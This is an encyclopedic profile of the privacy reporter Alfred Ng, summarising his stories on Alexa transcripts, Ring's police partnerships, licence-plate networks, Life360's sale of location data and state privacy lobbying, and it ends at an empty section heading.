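# Alfred Ng: technology reporter at CNET, The Markup and Politico

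## Who is Alfred Ng, and what did he report at CNET?

Alfred Ng is an American journalist who reports on data privacy, surveillance and technology policy. He joined the political news outlet Politico in June 2022. Before that, he was an enterprise reporter (one who develops original stories rather than mainly following daily news) at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology. Before The Markup, he spent roughly four years at the technology news site CNET, where he wrote the stories on Amazon, Google and the police covered in this section.

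Ng graduated from Syracuse University in 2015 with a journalism degree. As a student he worked on the campus newspaper, The Daily Orange, and interned at the Brooklyn Paper and the New York Daily News, according to Roush (2016), in *CNET hires Ng as a reporter in New York*. His later employers give different descriptions of his first professional job, at the Daily News. Politico's managing editor, Clea Benson, called him an engagement editor and freelance reporter in a hiring memo printed by Talking Biz News. The Markup describes him as a reporter covering police and crime. Roush, writing just as Ng left the paper, called him an associate engagement editor who ran its social media accounts and also broke local news. Roush's account is the oldest and probably the best. It also explains the other two, since Ng's staff job was social media and he reported in addition to it.

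CNET hired Ng in September 2016 as a general assignment reporter in New York. He became a senior reporter and came to focus on cybersecurity and privacy, though Benson's memo has "cybersecurity and politics". Benson also wrote that Ng hosted a daily podcast, but "co-hosted" may be more accurate. The news editor Roger Cheng was the main presenter of CNET's weekday show, which was called The 3:59 in mid-2019 and later The Daily Charge. The listing for the extended version, *The Daily SUPERCharge*, names Ng as one of four reporters on it in 2020.

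CNET was still publishing Ng's articles in August 2020. He then joined The Markup, where he investigated the family safety app Life360 and its sale of location data. He left in June 2022 and started at Politico on June 28.

### The Alexa transcripts

In May 2019, Ng reported in *Amazon Alexa transcripts live on, even after you delete voice records* that Amazon kept the text of Alexa requests after customers deleted the audio. When an Echo speaker detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", it sends audio to Amazon's servers, where a program turns the speech into text. Each request therefore leaves both an audio file and a transcript. The blogger Dissent (2019) reposted the article's opening on May 10 under the same title, credited to Ng.

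Ng wrote that customers had no option to delete the text logs. An Amazon spokesperson told him that deleting a recording also removed the matching transcript from Alexa's main systems "and many subsystems", and that the company was still working on the rest. Ng found a reason for the remaining copies in a white paper from the previous July, in which Amazon wrote that it stored text "for machine learning purposes" and deleted it only when the training was complete. Amazon did not clarify how long the training took.

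He asked Amazon's competitors the same question. Google told him it removed both the audio and the text when a user deleted an entry. Apple said it tied Siri recordings to a random identifier and never to a person's account. Ng also pointed out that the practice wasn't limited to Amazon's own speakers, because any device running Alexa, such as Facebook's Portal, sent its requests to Amazon.

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, on May 23. Gizmodo's *Amazon Confirms It Keeps Alexa Transcripts You Can’t Delete* quotes him as citing "recent reporting" that customers had less control over their privacy than Amazon had indicated. He asked how long the company kept Alexa transcripts, whether users could delete them, what Amazon used them for and whether it made them anonymous.

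Amazon (2019) answered on June 28 in a letter signed by Brian Huseman, its vice president for public policy. Huseman wrote that Amazon kept recordings and transcripts until the customer chose to delete them. He repeated what the spokesperson had told Ng, that deleted transcripts already disappeared from Alexa's primary storage and that there was "an ongoing effort" to clear them from the other systems. He also admitted that even after a deletion, Amazon and the outside developers whose apps run on Alexa might keep other records of an exchange, including what Alexa had done in response.

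He gave three justifications. First, he argued that some records are unavoidable, because a customer who orders a pizza or a car through Alexa has made a transaction, and a customer who sets an anniversary reminder does not expect it to be deleted along with the recording. Second, he said speech varies by region, dialect, age and impairment, so Amazon needed real recordings and transcripts from many kinds of people to train the software. Third, he said the transcripts let customers check how Alexa had interpreted their speech.

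The first argument is sound for orders and reminders, but it does not explain why Amazon should keep the transcript of a deleted question about the weather. The second explains why Amazon wanted the text, but it does not show that customers had agreed to let Amazon keep it after they pressed delete. On anonymity, Huseman replied that Amazon had to keep the transcripts attached to customers' accounts to show them their own history, so the transcripts were in effect not anonymous.

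CNET obtained the letter, and Ng reported on it at the start of July. FlowingData's *Amazon stores voice recordings indefinitely* reproduces part of his account. Coons was not satisfied with the response, and said in a statement to CNET, quoted by Android Authority, that it "leaves open the possibility" that transcripts remained on some of Amazon's servers after a user had deleted the recording.

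Four years later, the same practice appeared in a federal case. The Department of Justice filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaint alleges that until mid-2019 Amazon deleted recordings on request but kept the transcripts in "residual data stores" and continued using them to improve its products. The practice was hard for customers to notice because, according to the complaint, choosing "delete recording" removed both the play button and the written text from the screen, as if both files had been deleted.

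The case therefore overlaps directly with Ng's story, though it was much broader. The government also accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely by default, failing to delete location data, and giving 30,000 employees access to voice recordings when about half of them had no business need for it. Amazon settled, and the FTC announced a $25 million civil penalty and a proposed order that would bar the company from using voice and location data to build or improve products once a customer had asked to have it deleted.

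It is unknown whether CNET's reporting helped prompt the case. According to the Department of Justice, the FTC first formally demanded information two months before September 2019, or in about July, soon after Ng's two stories. But in the same week as the first story, 19 consumer and public health advocates had filed a complaint with the FTC about the children's version of the Echo. That complaint is at least as likely to have prompted the case, which came to centre on children's data. Amazon now says in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that deleting transcripts removes them from its cloud, but it still reserves the right to keep other records of the interaction, much as Huseman did in 2019.

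### Police and Ring doorbells

In June 2019, CNET published *Amazon's helping police build a surveillance network with Ring doorbells*, about local police departments' dealings with Ring, a doorbell camera maker that Amazon had bought in 2018 for a reported $1 billion. Benson's memo credits Ng with covering "how Amazon helped police build a surveillance network with Ring doorbells", which closely matches the headline.

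By then, more than 50 police departments had partnered with Ring. Each department got a dashboard where officers could select an area and time and ask camera owners there for footage. If an owner refused, police needed to subpoena Ring. Officers' requests went through Neighbors, Ring's free app for sharing clips and crime alerts, so departments benefited whenever a resident installed the app or a household bought a camera.

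Police departments therefore sought both. In several cities, Ring donated one camera for every 20 people who signed up for the app. Police in Hampton, Virginia, received 15 free cameras and were deciding which blocks should get them. El Monte, California, gave cameras as rewards for crime tips. Other places offered discounts of up to $125, sometimes from public funds. Hammond, Indiana, offered $37,500 in subsidies, half from the city and half from Ring, and sold 500 cameras in about a week. Houston's police went furthest by requiring giveaway winners to agree to provide access to their cameras on request, which removed the choice that Ring said its customers always had.

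Police gained camera coverage they could not otherwise have afforded. In Bloomfield, New Jersey, a town of about 50,000, Captain Vincent Kerney had set up a voluntary register of security cameras in 2017 and signed up around 442 places, mostly businesses. He estimated that the town now had ten times as many Ring cameras as anything else. Police in Hammond said they could also take a car from a doorbell clip, look it up in their licence plate reader system and find the owner's address.

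Probably the most important objection in the story came from Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A department that wants to put its own cameras in a neighbourhood has to plan them, price them and perhaps defend them before the city council. When residents buy the cameras, there is no such debate. Eric Piza, a criminologist at John Jay College, thought the customers would probably not mind police seeing the street outside, since they had bought cameras because they worried about crime. He was less comfortable with police acting in a company's interest. Ring charged from $3 a month to store footage, so 600 new subscribers in Hammond would repay its $18,750 contribution in under a year.

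The story also suggests that the network was weaker in practice than it looked on the map. Kerney had sent about ten requests in two weeks, and most had gone unanswered. When his officers then knocked on doors, people were much more cooperative. Mohammad Tajsar, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California, doubted that consent given to an officer on the doorstep was voluntary.

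Ring responded immediately, telling CNET that it did not support giveaways that obliged people to share footage and that it was working with its police partners to end them. The number of partnerships kept growing. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Amazon's Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* that Ring put it at 405 at the end of August. Ng was one of several reporters on the subject, and Maass's organisation, the EFF, credited Motherboard and Gizmodo alongside CNET for what the public had learned about it.

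In 2020 CNET tested Ring's main selling point, that its cameras make neighbourhoods safer. Using property crime figures from three of Ring's earliest police partners, it compared monthly thefts in the 12 months before each partnership with the 12 months after. Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime* quotes the result, "minimal impact". A police commander in Green Bay, Wisconsin, reported a 6% fall in property crime in 2019 and said it had nothing to do with Ring. Data from three cities without a comparison group cannot rule out a small effect, but they are enough to show that Ring's own partners could not support its claim. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab later found that the cameras may have had little or no effect on crime in Los Angeles, according to Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?*. The Markup's biography of Ng lists this debunking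 of crime-reduction claims among his achievements at CNET. He returned to Ring at Politico in 2023, with a story about a police warrant for one customer's footage.

### Licence plates and search terms

On August 18, 2020, Ng reported that Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read licence plates, was starting the Total Analytics Law Officers Network, or TALON, a service to link its police customers. Flock had about 400 law enforcement agencies as customers and cameras in 700 cities, and agencies that opted in would be able to view camera data from other regions, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *License plate tracking for police set to go nationwide*. Combining plate records from hundreds of towns can help reconstruct a car's journey across the country.

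SADO's *Geofence Warrants Locate People Near Crime-Scenes* (2020), a bulletin for criminal defence lawyers in Michigan, cited Ng's story the following month and set out the objections. These included a 2015 EFF finding that Black and Hispanic drivers were likely to be scanned, and documents showing that federal immigration agents used a plate database that took in at least 150 million scans a month.

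In August 2020, Ng's headline, "set to go nationwide", was a forecast, because the nationwide network still depended on agencies agreeing to share. The forecast has proved accurate, and by July 2025 the ACLU's Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, was describing a private national database that officers around the country could search. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* puts the number of plate readers in the United States at over 100,000, most of them Flock's.

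CNET's other big police story of that year, in October, was about keyword warrants, which are court orders that make a search company identify everyone who searched for a given term. Unlike an ordinary warrant, a keyword warrant doesn't require police to start with a suspect. Robert Snell of The Detroit News found the court record behind the story, according to Engadget's *Google is sharing user data tied to search keywords with law enforcement*. CNET followed up on his find by looking into how often Google receives such orders.

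The case was an arson in Kissimmee, Florida, where someone had set fire to the car of a witness in the racketeering case against the singer R. Kelly. In June 2020 a federal magistrate judge in New York authorised a warrant for Google users who had searched for the address of the house shortly before the fire. Google's records showed three such searches from two IP addresses, one the day before the fire and two about an hour before it, according to the security technologist Schneier in *Google Responds to Warrants for “About” Searches*. Verizon traced both IP addresses to an account belonging to Michael Williams, an associate of Kelly's. Agents then obtained a warrant for his Google account and found searches for "witness intimidation" and for countries without an extradition treaty with the United States. Phone location data placed him on the road from Georgia to Kissimmee. Agents arrested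 him for arson and witness tampering.

His lawyer, Todd Spodek, planned to challenge the warrant because it targeted anyone who had searched for certain words. Schneier made the more fundamental objection that a company can only report who searched for a term if it has kept a record of what everybody searched for. The intrusion looks small in this case, since few strangers look up a private address in the hours before a fire there. A warrant for searches of a medical term or the location of a protest would include far more people who had done nothing wrong.

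Richard Salgado, Google's director of law enforcement and information security, replied for the company. He said that Google requires a warrant and pushes to narrow demands that are too broad, sometimes by objecting in court. He also said that such requests make up "less than 1% of total warrants", but did not give the total. Google declined to tell CNET how many keyword warrants it had received since 2017, when police in Minnesota used one in a fraud case.

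### Facial recognition

Ng's early reporting on artificial intelligence was CNET's coverage of facial recognition. The software turns a face into a set of measurements and compares them with a stored list, so its usefulness depends on who is on the list and who controls it. A 2019 story covered its use in shops. According to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Now Capable Of Getting You Kicked Out*, the danger is that if one store marks a customer as a threat, every business in the data-sharing network may treat that person as one. Neither this excerpt nor the one from the keyword warrant story in beSpacific's *Google is giving data to police based on search keywords* names the reporter, so it is less certain that Ng wrote those two stories than that he wrote the Alexa and licence plate stories.

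The evidence is better for schools, because The Markup's biography singles out his work on them. CNET published *Facial recognition in schools* in January 2020, shortly before the second anniversary of the shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which 17 people died. After the shooting, the software company RealNetworks had offered its facial recognition system, SAFR, free to schools in the United States and Canada. Thousands asked about it and dozens began using it. The system was meant to spot strangers on camera before they reached a classroom.

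The story was unusual because the doubts came from the seller. Mike Vance, SAFR's senior director of product management, told CNET that most school shootings are committed by people nobody would have thought to put on a watchlist. "You have to know who you're looking out for," he said. This is a stronger objection than a complaint about accuracy, because even a perfect system would find no match for a student with no record who walks into his own school.

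New York has since banned facial recognition in its schools. Education Week (2023) reported that its use there had been on pause since 2020, when the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the state education department over a system in Lockport, outside Buffalo. Lockport planned to identify adults on school grounds who were in a database of potential threats, not to identify students. Vance had said this kind of watchlist would miss most school shooters.

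## What did his investigations at The Markup find, and what followed?

After CNET, Ng worked at The Markup, a newsroom that builds its own tools for testing technology, such as Blacklight, which scans websites for hidden trackers. It often publishes the data and methods behind its stories. Its *location data industry*, for example, contains the files for a survey that Ng worked on in 2021. In *Meet the App That Is Selling Families' Location Data* (2021), editor-in-chief Julia Angwin says that reporters may grant anonymity only to sources who could face retribution. Ng was an enterprise reporter covering privacy and surveillance, and he could spend months on one subject. His largest project there was on the sale of location data.

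### Facial recognition and audits of algorithms

Ng continued to cover facial recognition. One story The Markup lists under his name reports that a school's software captured a student's face more than 1,000 times in a week.

Ng's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) is also about the firms that companies hire to check whether their software discriminates. One auditor estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable ones. Ng's main example was HireVue, which sells employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs software for assessing job candidates. After critics accused the software of bias, HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and announced that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

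The audit could not support that claim for HireVue's software as a whole. ORCAA had looked at a single test for people early in their careers. It had interviewed employees, customers and candidates but had not examined the code or the training data. HireVue replied that it had made the report public, that its press release stated the limits, and that ORCAA had asked for the narrow scope.

The auditors Ng interviewed said the industry had no standard for what an audit had to include, nondisclosure agreements covered almost all the reports, and a company that learned of a fault had no duty to fix it. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that their client could not fix and could no longer deny knowing about. A 2019 bill in Congress would have required companies to audit their algorithms and correct any bias they found,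 but it never came to a vote.

The Markup tested Facebook without the company's consent in a project called Citizen Browser, and it lists several of the resulting stories under Ng's name. In one, The Markup found four companies targeting ads for financial products at particular age groups, which violated Facebook's policy.

### The market for location data

In September 2021, Ng and Jon Keegan, an investigative data journalist, published a survey of companies that trade in mobile phone location data. Their article in The Markup, *There’s a Multibillion-Dollar Market for Your Phone’s Location Data*, names 47 of these companies, in a market worth an estimated $12 billion.

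The trade begins when a user lets an app see the phone's location, perhaps for a map or a weather forecast. Many apps contain a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from another company, and some SDKs send the phone's location to their maker. Twelve of the 47 companies advertised such kits to app developers, offering money or services in return. Data brokers, which buy, package and sell personal data, then combine records from many apps. Their customers include retailers, hedge funds, political campaigns and government agencies. One broker was asking $240,000 a year for a single dataset.

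Keegan and Ng asked all the companies where their data came from. Many did not answer, and only Foursquare named any apps, which were its own. Bill Daddi, a spokesperson for the broker Cuebiq, argued that users clearly understood the trade, because in some apps fewer than 20% agreed to share their location. But a low rate shows only that many people refuse when asked, not that those who agree know who will buy the data. Yiannis Tsiounis, who runs the analytics firm Advan Research, conceded that the permission message has room for about one line and that most people never read the privacy policy it links to.

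The survey therefore left out the names of the apps that supplied the data. A week later, The Markup's *Help Us Find the Apps That Sell Your Location* (2021) asked readers for tips. Keegan and Ng eventually found several people in the industry who pointed them to one app, Life360.

### Life360

The Life360 app shows family members each other's location, driving speed and phone battery level. In December 2021, when it had 33 million users, Keegan and Ng reported in The Markup's *The Popular Family Safety App Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data* that the company was selling users' locations to about a dozen data brokers.

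Two of their four sources were former Life360 employees. The others had worked for brokers that bought the data, one at Cuebiq and one at X-Mode. All four spoke anonymously because they still worked in the data industry. The reporters also saw an email in which a Life360 executive identified SafeGraph, another broker, as a major partner, and they used public records to trace some of the brokers' sales to government agencies. Life360's founder and chief executive, Chris Hulls, confirmed the main finding, saying that the company had "approximately one dozen data partners" and that X-Mode was one of them. He would not name the rest, citing confidentiality clauses, but said he would support a law requiring companies to disclose them.

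The four former employees also described Life360 as one of the industry's largest sources of data. That claim is harder to establish, and Hulls said he could not confirm or deny it. Life360's revenue from data sales grew from $693,000 in 2016 to $16 million in 2020, when it made up nearly 20% of the company's total revenue. Life360 earned another $6 million from Arity, a driving analytics company owned by the insurer Allstate, but still lost $16.3 million. Hulls said data sales kept the core service free for most users.

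Life360's app asked for permission to track the phone at all times and did not function without it. Small print on the permission screen mentioned sharing with partners for purposes including "tailored advertising". The phone sent its location to Life360's servers, where the company removed names, email addresses and phone numbers. Life360 then transferred the records from its servers to the brokers. The records still included the phone's coordinates and its mobile advertising ID, a code that lets companies link a phone's activity across apps without a name.

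A former employee said this could happen within 20 minutes. Hulls called that "directionally accurate" for some partners and said uses such as traffic estimates need very fresh data.

Apple and Google could not see the final transfer, because the sale happened between two companies' servers after the data had left the app. They can scan an app for a broker's SDK, or run the app and watch where it sends data, but a family tracking app has to send locations to its maker, so that traffic would not reveal a sale. Serge Egelman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in The Markup's *Who Is Policing the Location Data Industry?* (2022) that the app stores could not do much about such transfers.

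Hulls denied that Life360 had chosen this method to avoid detection. He said the company had started building its own location technology in 2008, before the data industry emerged, and avoided outside SDKs that could drain the battery. That is a plausible reason for Life360 to collect the data itself, but it does not explain why the company was able to sell location data when Google's rules prohibit developers from doing so. Google did not explain this either.

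The company's claim to have "de-identified" the data was weaker. Former employees said the company did not blur the coordinates, combine users into groups or hash the data (replace identifying details with a scrambled code). Hulls replied that some partners received hashed data and that only certain customers, such as Cuebiq, received raw data. The former X-Mode engineer said X-Mode received raw data too.

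Removing names achieves little if the advertising ID remains. Unlike a name, which many people can share, the ID belongs to one phone, and a buyer can use it to join records from different apps and brokers. Wolfie Christl, who researches digital tracking, called it "a much better identifier than a name". Location data can also identify people. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school probably belongs to a teenager who lives there. (Life360's policy was not to sell data on users under 13.) Angwin cited research in which four location points were enough to identify 95% of individuals. Hulls said that every contract prohibited buyers from re-identifying users and that he knew of no case in which one had. But a contract does not make re-identification difficult, and Life360 might never find out if a buyer did it.

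Hulls gave a similar answer about government surveillance. X-Mode had sold location data to the US Department of Defense. Hulls said that in 2020 Life360 had prohibited selling its data to government agencies for law enforcement, though it had been selling data since at least 2016. As he described it, the ban did not cover military uses. He also acknowledged that monitoring what partners did was a challenge.

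Users could opt out of the sales, and Hulls said millions had. The setting was three menus deep, and the permission screen did not mention it.

### What Life360 stopped selling

On January 26, 2022, less than two months after the story, Life360 told investors that it would stop selling precise location data to everyone except Arity. It would also sell aggregated data to Placer.ai, a company that analyses visits to shops and other places. Hulls gave the example of a count of 150 people driving past a supermarket. He did not tell The Markup which company would aggregate the data (*Life360 Says It Will Stop Selling Precise Location Data*, 2022). If Placer.ai did, Life360 would still be giving it individual records.

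Hulls said the change was meant to reduce business risk. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, welcomed it but said "it should not have taken public shaming by journalists". Life360 later disclosed in its annual report, quoted in The Markup's *Following Markup Investigation, U.S. Regulators Questioned Life360’s Data Practices* (2022), that US regulators had asked about its data practices, including after the article appeared. The company did not name the regulators.

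Hulls had told investors to expect no loss of revenue, and the change seems to have cost Life360 little. Its revenue from data sales and Arity was $25 million in 2021. For 2023, it reported "other revenue" of $25.5 million and attributed a modest fall from the previous year to its move to a single data partnership. The two categories may not match exactly.

In January 2023, a Florida family filed a proposed class action that cited the investigation and accused Life360 of selling location data without permission. The Markup's *Life360 Sued for Selling Location Data* (2023) reported that the judge had paused the case so the two sides could try mediation. Texas sued Arity in January 2025, alleging that it had illegally collected and sold location data from millions of people's phones, and named Life360 as one of Arity's sources.

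By then Life360 had found another way to sell data about its users. The Capitol Forum's *Life360* (2025) describes more than 4,600 Life360 "segments" on a marketplace run by the data company LiveRamp. A segment is a group of people an advertiser can target, such as frequent visitors to bars, or parents of children aged 6 to 10. Life360 said it had been selling segments there since August 2024 and gave LiveRamp no precise location data. Advertisers therefore could not see anyone's route on a map, but they could target particular people based on where they had been, which is very different from counting cars outside a supermarket. About 3.6 million users asked to opt out of data sales in 2024, equivalent to less than 5% of the 83 million users the app had by mid-2025.

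Advertising has since become a larger part of the company's plans. In April 2026, after buying the advertising company Nativo, Life360 (2026) told shareholders that its "first-party family location data" let brands target ads in ways they couldn't elsewhere. Life360 (2026) also reported that the app had 97.8 million monthly users in the first quarter of that year, about three times as many as when Keegan and Ng wrote about it. Their story led the company to end most of the sales they described, but it still uses family location data to make money.

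### The apps that supplied X-Mode

The day after Life360's announcement, Keegan and Ng identified 107 other apps that had supplied data to X-Mode. The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People’s Location* (2022) uses a sample of X-Mode's data from 2018 and 2019, with more than 50,000 location points from over 20,000 advertising IDs. A former X-Mode employee provided the sample, and a second former employee said it appeared authentic. Eight of the apps' publishers replied, and all confirmed that they had sold data to X-Mode but had since stopped.

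Many of the apps were ordinary utilities, such as barcode scanners and compasses. Others were more sensitive, including Bro, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, and four Muslim prayer apps besides those that the news site Motherboard had already linked to X-Mode. Bro's founder said he had stopped sharing data after learning that brokers could use details such as a home address to identify its users.

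The story also explains why small developers sold location data. The maker of a stock trading game received $800 to $1,000 a month from X-Mode, about a quarter of his revenue, for data his app did not need. X-Mode sold data to the US Air Force for $283,125 in 2019 and $140,000 in 2020. It was unclear which apps' data had reached the military, but three developers said they left X-Mode after learning of those dealings.

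The list is almost certainly incomplete. All the data in the sample seems to have come through X-Mode's SDK, and two former employees said the company received more data through direct server transfers, the method Life360 used. Digital Envoy had bought X-Mode in August 2021, before the list appeared, and renamed it Outlogic. The new owners said they had stopped sending US location data to military contractors.

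### Life360's account security

In February 2022, The Markup examined whether outsiders could get into Life360 accounts, which show a family's location in real time. The reporters used a voluntary standard from the Open Web Application Security Project, a nonprofit that promotes app security. Life360 failed six of the 19 tests they could run, passed 11 and partly passed two, according to The Markup's *Family Safety App Touting Digital Security Leaves Its Own Users’ Sensitive Data* (2022).

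In one test, a script entered more than 500 wrong passwords for one of the reporters' own accounts in just over 16 minutes. Life360 did not block the script and accepted the correct password on the next attempt. The standard allows at most 100 failures an hour. Life360 also had no two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a texted code, and it let users choose "password" as their password.

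Former employees said executives had known about the weaknesses and put growth first. The company's head of security, Chris Robertson, strongly disagreed with what he called the accusations in the reporters' questions. He pointed to internal and external audits, and said hacked accounts were extremely rare and usually the result of a family member inviting someone into a shared account. The tests show that Life360 lacked common defences against break-ins, which is compatible with his claim that they were rare.

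Attackers twice tried to log in to Life360 accounts in 2023 with email addresses and passwords obtained elsewhere, a method the story had warned about (Life360, 2023). The company said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed users' locations. In a separate breach in March 2024, about 443,000 email addresses leaked, most with names and phone numbers, according to Have I Been Pwned (2024), a service that tracks stolen data.

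### Lobbying on state privacy laws

The sale of location data was largely legal because the United States had no general federal privacy law. States had begun to write their own, and in May 2022 Ng and his colleague Todd Feathers reported on how technology companies were influencing them. Feathers had covered the subject the year before in The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*, which identified 14 states with bills based on an industry-backed model or something weaker.

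Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, reviewed hearing testimony, public comments and lobbying records from all 31 states that had considered consumer privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft or the industry groups TechNet and the State Privacy and Security Coalition while those bills were under consideration. One California firm, Politicom Law, had ties to 75 of the 445.

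The count of 445 lobbyists may be too low, because several states had no up-to-date records. Some of the 445 may also have been working on matters other than privacy, since many states do not require lobbyists to name the bills they try to influence. In Colorado, where the records are more precise, 15 lobbyists for the five companies reported working on the state's privacy bill.

Utah is the clearest example of how the lobbying worked. In late 2019, a lawyer for California technology companies called State Senator Kirk Cullimore, complained that California's new privacy law was burdensome and suggested that Utah pass a simpler one. The lawyer sent draft language, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. During the next two legislative sessions, the five companies had 23 active lobbyists in Utah, 13 of whom had never registered there before. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition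 helped Cullimore present a revised version. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group to ask for stronger protections at the public hearings. The governor signed the bill in March 2022.

Across the country, the companies wanted laws that did not let consumers sue, defined the "sale" of data narrowly, and made people opt out on each website instead of once for all of them. They also argued for uniform rules, so that a business operating in many states could meet one set of requirements. The coalition told Feathers and Ng that companies need "predictability and stability". Its representatives and their allies urged other states to copy Virginia's 2021 law. That law's sponsor, Dave Marsden, said the first draft came from an Amazon lobbyist, and defended the arrangement by saying that nobody else was trying to write a bill.

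Complying with many different state laws is costly, but a strict law adopted everywhere would solve that problem as well as a weak one. The lobbyists also didn't push for uniformity consistently. According to Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws*, a Montana senator discovered that they were promoting Utah's law in his state while accepting a stronger model in Maryland. Color of Change used the 445 figure as evidence in its campaign for a strict bill in Massachusetts. Ng reported on privacy lobbyists again at Politico.

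### A children's hospital and connected cars

In June 2022, shortly before Ng left, The Markup reported that Nemours Children's Health, which serves nearly half a million families, was sending appointment details to Facebook. It did so through the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install to measure and target advertising. When a parent booked online, the pixel sent Facebook their IP address, the doctor and specialty, and in some cases the child's name, according to The Markup's *This Children’s Hospital Network Was Giving Kids’ Information to Facebook* (2022).

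The pixel hashed the names first, but Facebook could still connect the booking to a parent's profile through its cookies. Lawyers and privacy experts thought this might violate the federal medical privacy law. Meta said it prohibited advertisers from sending sensitive information and had filters to catch it, but did not say whether it had kept the Nemours data. Nemours removed the Facebook pixel after an earlier Markup story about dozens of other hospitals, and removed many of the site's other trackers after The Markup contacted it.

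Ng's last story with Keegan, *Who Is Collecting Data from Your Car?*, came out in The Markup in July 2022, when Ng was already at Politico. It identifies 37 companies that are part of the market for data from internet-connected cars. A car's sensors record data such as location, speed and braking, which the car sends to the manufacturer over a mobile connection. The manufacturer can pass the data to a "vehicle data hub", which combines data from many makes of car and sells access or analysis to customers such as insurers, advertisers and city planners.

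Many of the companies said they anonymized the data, but a car's movements can reveal who drives it, a weakness Life360's data shared. Most cars also had nothing like a phone's privacy settings, so drivers had less control than phone users. The business was still small. Otonomo, a hub that claimed to draw data from 50 million vehicles, had just over $1 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2022 and lost $15 million. A year later, researchers at the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation found that most major carmakers admitted they might be selling personal data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Wiretaps on wheels’* (2023).

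## What has he covered at Politico, and how did AI enter his beat?

Politico hired Ng to cover the politics of data privacy. The hiring memo, printed by Talking Biz News, listed three subjects for him to cover: how businesses make money from personal data, what Congress might do to restrain them, and the fear that other governments could buy data on Americans. Ng had already covered these kinds of businesses for years. When he arrived in the summer of 2022, Congress seemed to be making progress on national privacy rules. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have set them, cleared a House committee that year with support from both parties.

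The bill advanced further than any earlier attempt at a general privacy law, according to *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a study of privacy lobbying written for the political reform group Issue One. It then died, and a successor failed in 2024. Both failed partly over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. State legislatures and the courts therefore continued to settle most privacy disputes.

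### A warrant for 21 cameras

In March 2023, Ng returned to Ring, the doorbell camera maker he had covered at CNET, with an article about Michael Larkin, a business owner in Hamilton, Ohio. AlterNet's *How doorbell apps are 'an ever-expanding web of surveillance'* names Ng as the reporter. The fullest account of the article is *Spying on Ourselves*, an Outside the Beltway blog post that quotes long passages and argues with them.

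Larkin had 21 Ring cameras on one account, with five outside his house, three inside it, and 13 in his store, which was far from his home. In the week of Thanksgiving 2022, the local police phoned him. They were investigating a neighbour over drugs and wanted video of "suspicious activity" between 5 and 7 p.m. on one night in October. Larkin agreed and sent clips of a car that had driven past more than 12 times.

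The police then asked for all the footage from October 25. Larkin refused, at first because his outdoor cameras recorded in bursts of 5 to 15 seconds and each clip could take up to a minute to download and send. He heard nothing more from the detective, but Ring emailed him to say that it had received a warrant signed by a local judge and would have to hand over his footage whether he agreed or not.

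The warrant listed the five outdoor cameras and one inside the house. It also covered any other camera on the account, including those in Larkin's living room, bedroom and the store. Larkin had about seven days to challenge it and thought a lawyer would cost too much. Ring told Ng that it questions demands it considers too broad. In this case it reviewed the warrant and sent everything the police had asked for.

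The police said they received no video from inside the house. Larkin said the indoor camera named in the warrant had been unplugged at the time, and the other two recorded only when his burglar alarm was on. The warrant covered his bedroom, but by luck there was no footage to send. The police statement did not mention the store, and Ring may well have handed over footage from there.

Ng used the case to explain a gap in the law. Police who want to search a building usually have to specify what they are looking for and in which room. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised wiretaps of electronic data, but it doesn't settle how much data police can demand with a warrant. Jennifer Lynch, the surveillance litigation director at the EFF, told him that the walls of a house limit a physical search, while an online account can hold an almost unlimited amount of data.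 Ng added that a warrant for emails or search histories is usually aimed at the suspect's own account, but a camera owner can be a bystander, as Larkin was.

State privacy laws would not have helped him. Ng wrote that all of them made an exception for law enforcement, as did the failed federal bill.

Outside the Beltway objected to the word "loophole" in Politico's headline, because a judge had approved the search, as the Fourth Amendment requires, and a company cannot treat a warrant as optional. The blog thought most of the demand was probably unreasonable, but that any fault lay with the judge who signed the warrant, not with Ring or an outdated statute. It also complained that the article did not mention the unplugged camera until near the end, although this detail "reframes the story considerably".

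The complaint about the camera is fair. The objection about the judge is partly right, but Ng had himself written that judges were failing to examine such warrants properly. The two accounts differ mainly on whether a new law would help. A judge who approves whatever the police request might well do the same under a stricter statute, but a legal limit on the amount of footage would at least give Ring, or a customer who could afford a lawyer, something definite to cite. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who criticised Ring in the article, had not introduced such a bill, as the blog pointed out with some irritation.

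Larkin's warrant was unusually broad, but warrants to Ring were becoming more common. The company reported 536 warrants in 2019 and 1,622 requests in the first half of 2022. Pixel Envy's *The Erosion of Personal Privacy Through Expansive Warrants and Home Surveillance* cites a chart in Ng's article that shows a total of 3,600 for 2022, though this may include other kinds of legal demand. More than 10 million Americans own the doorbells, so some of the growth reflects the number of cameras.

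### Ring's dealings with police since 2023

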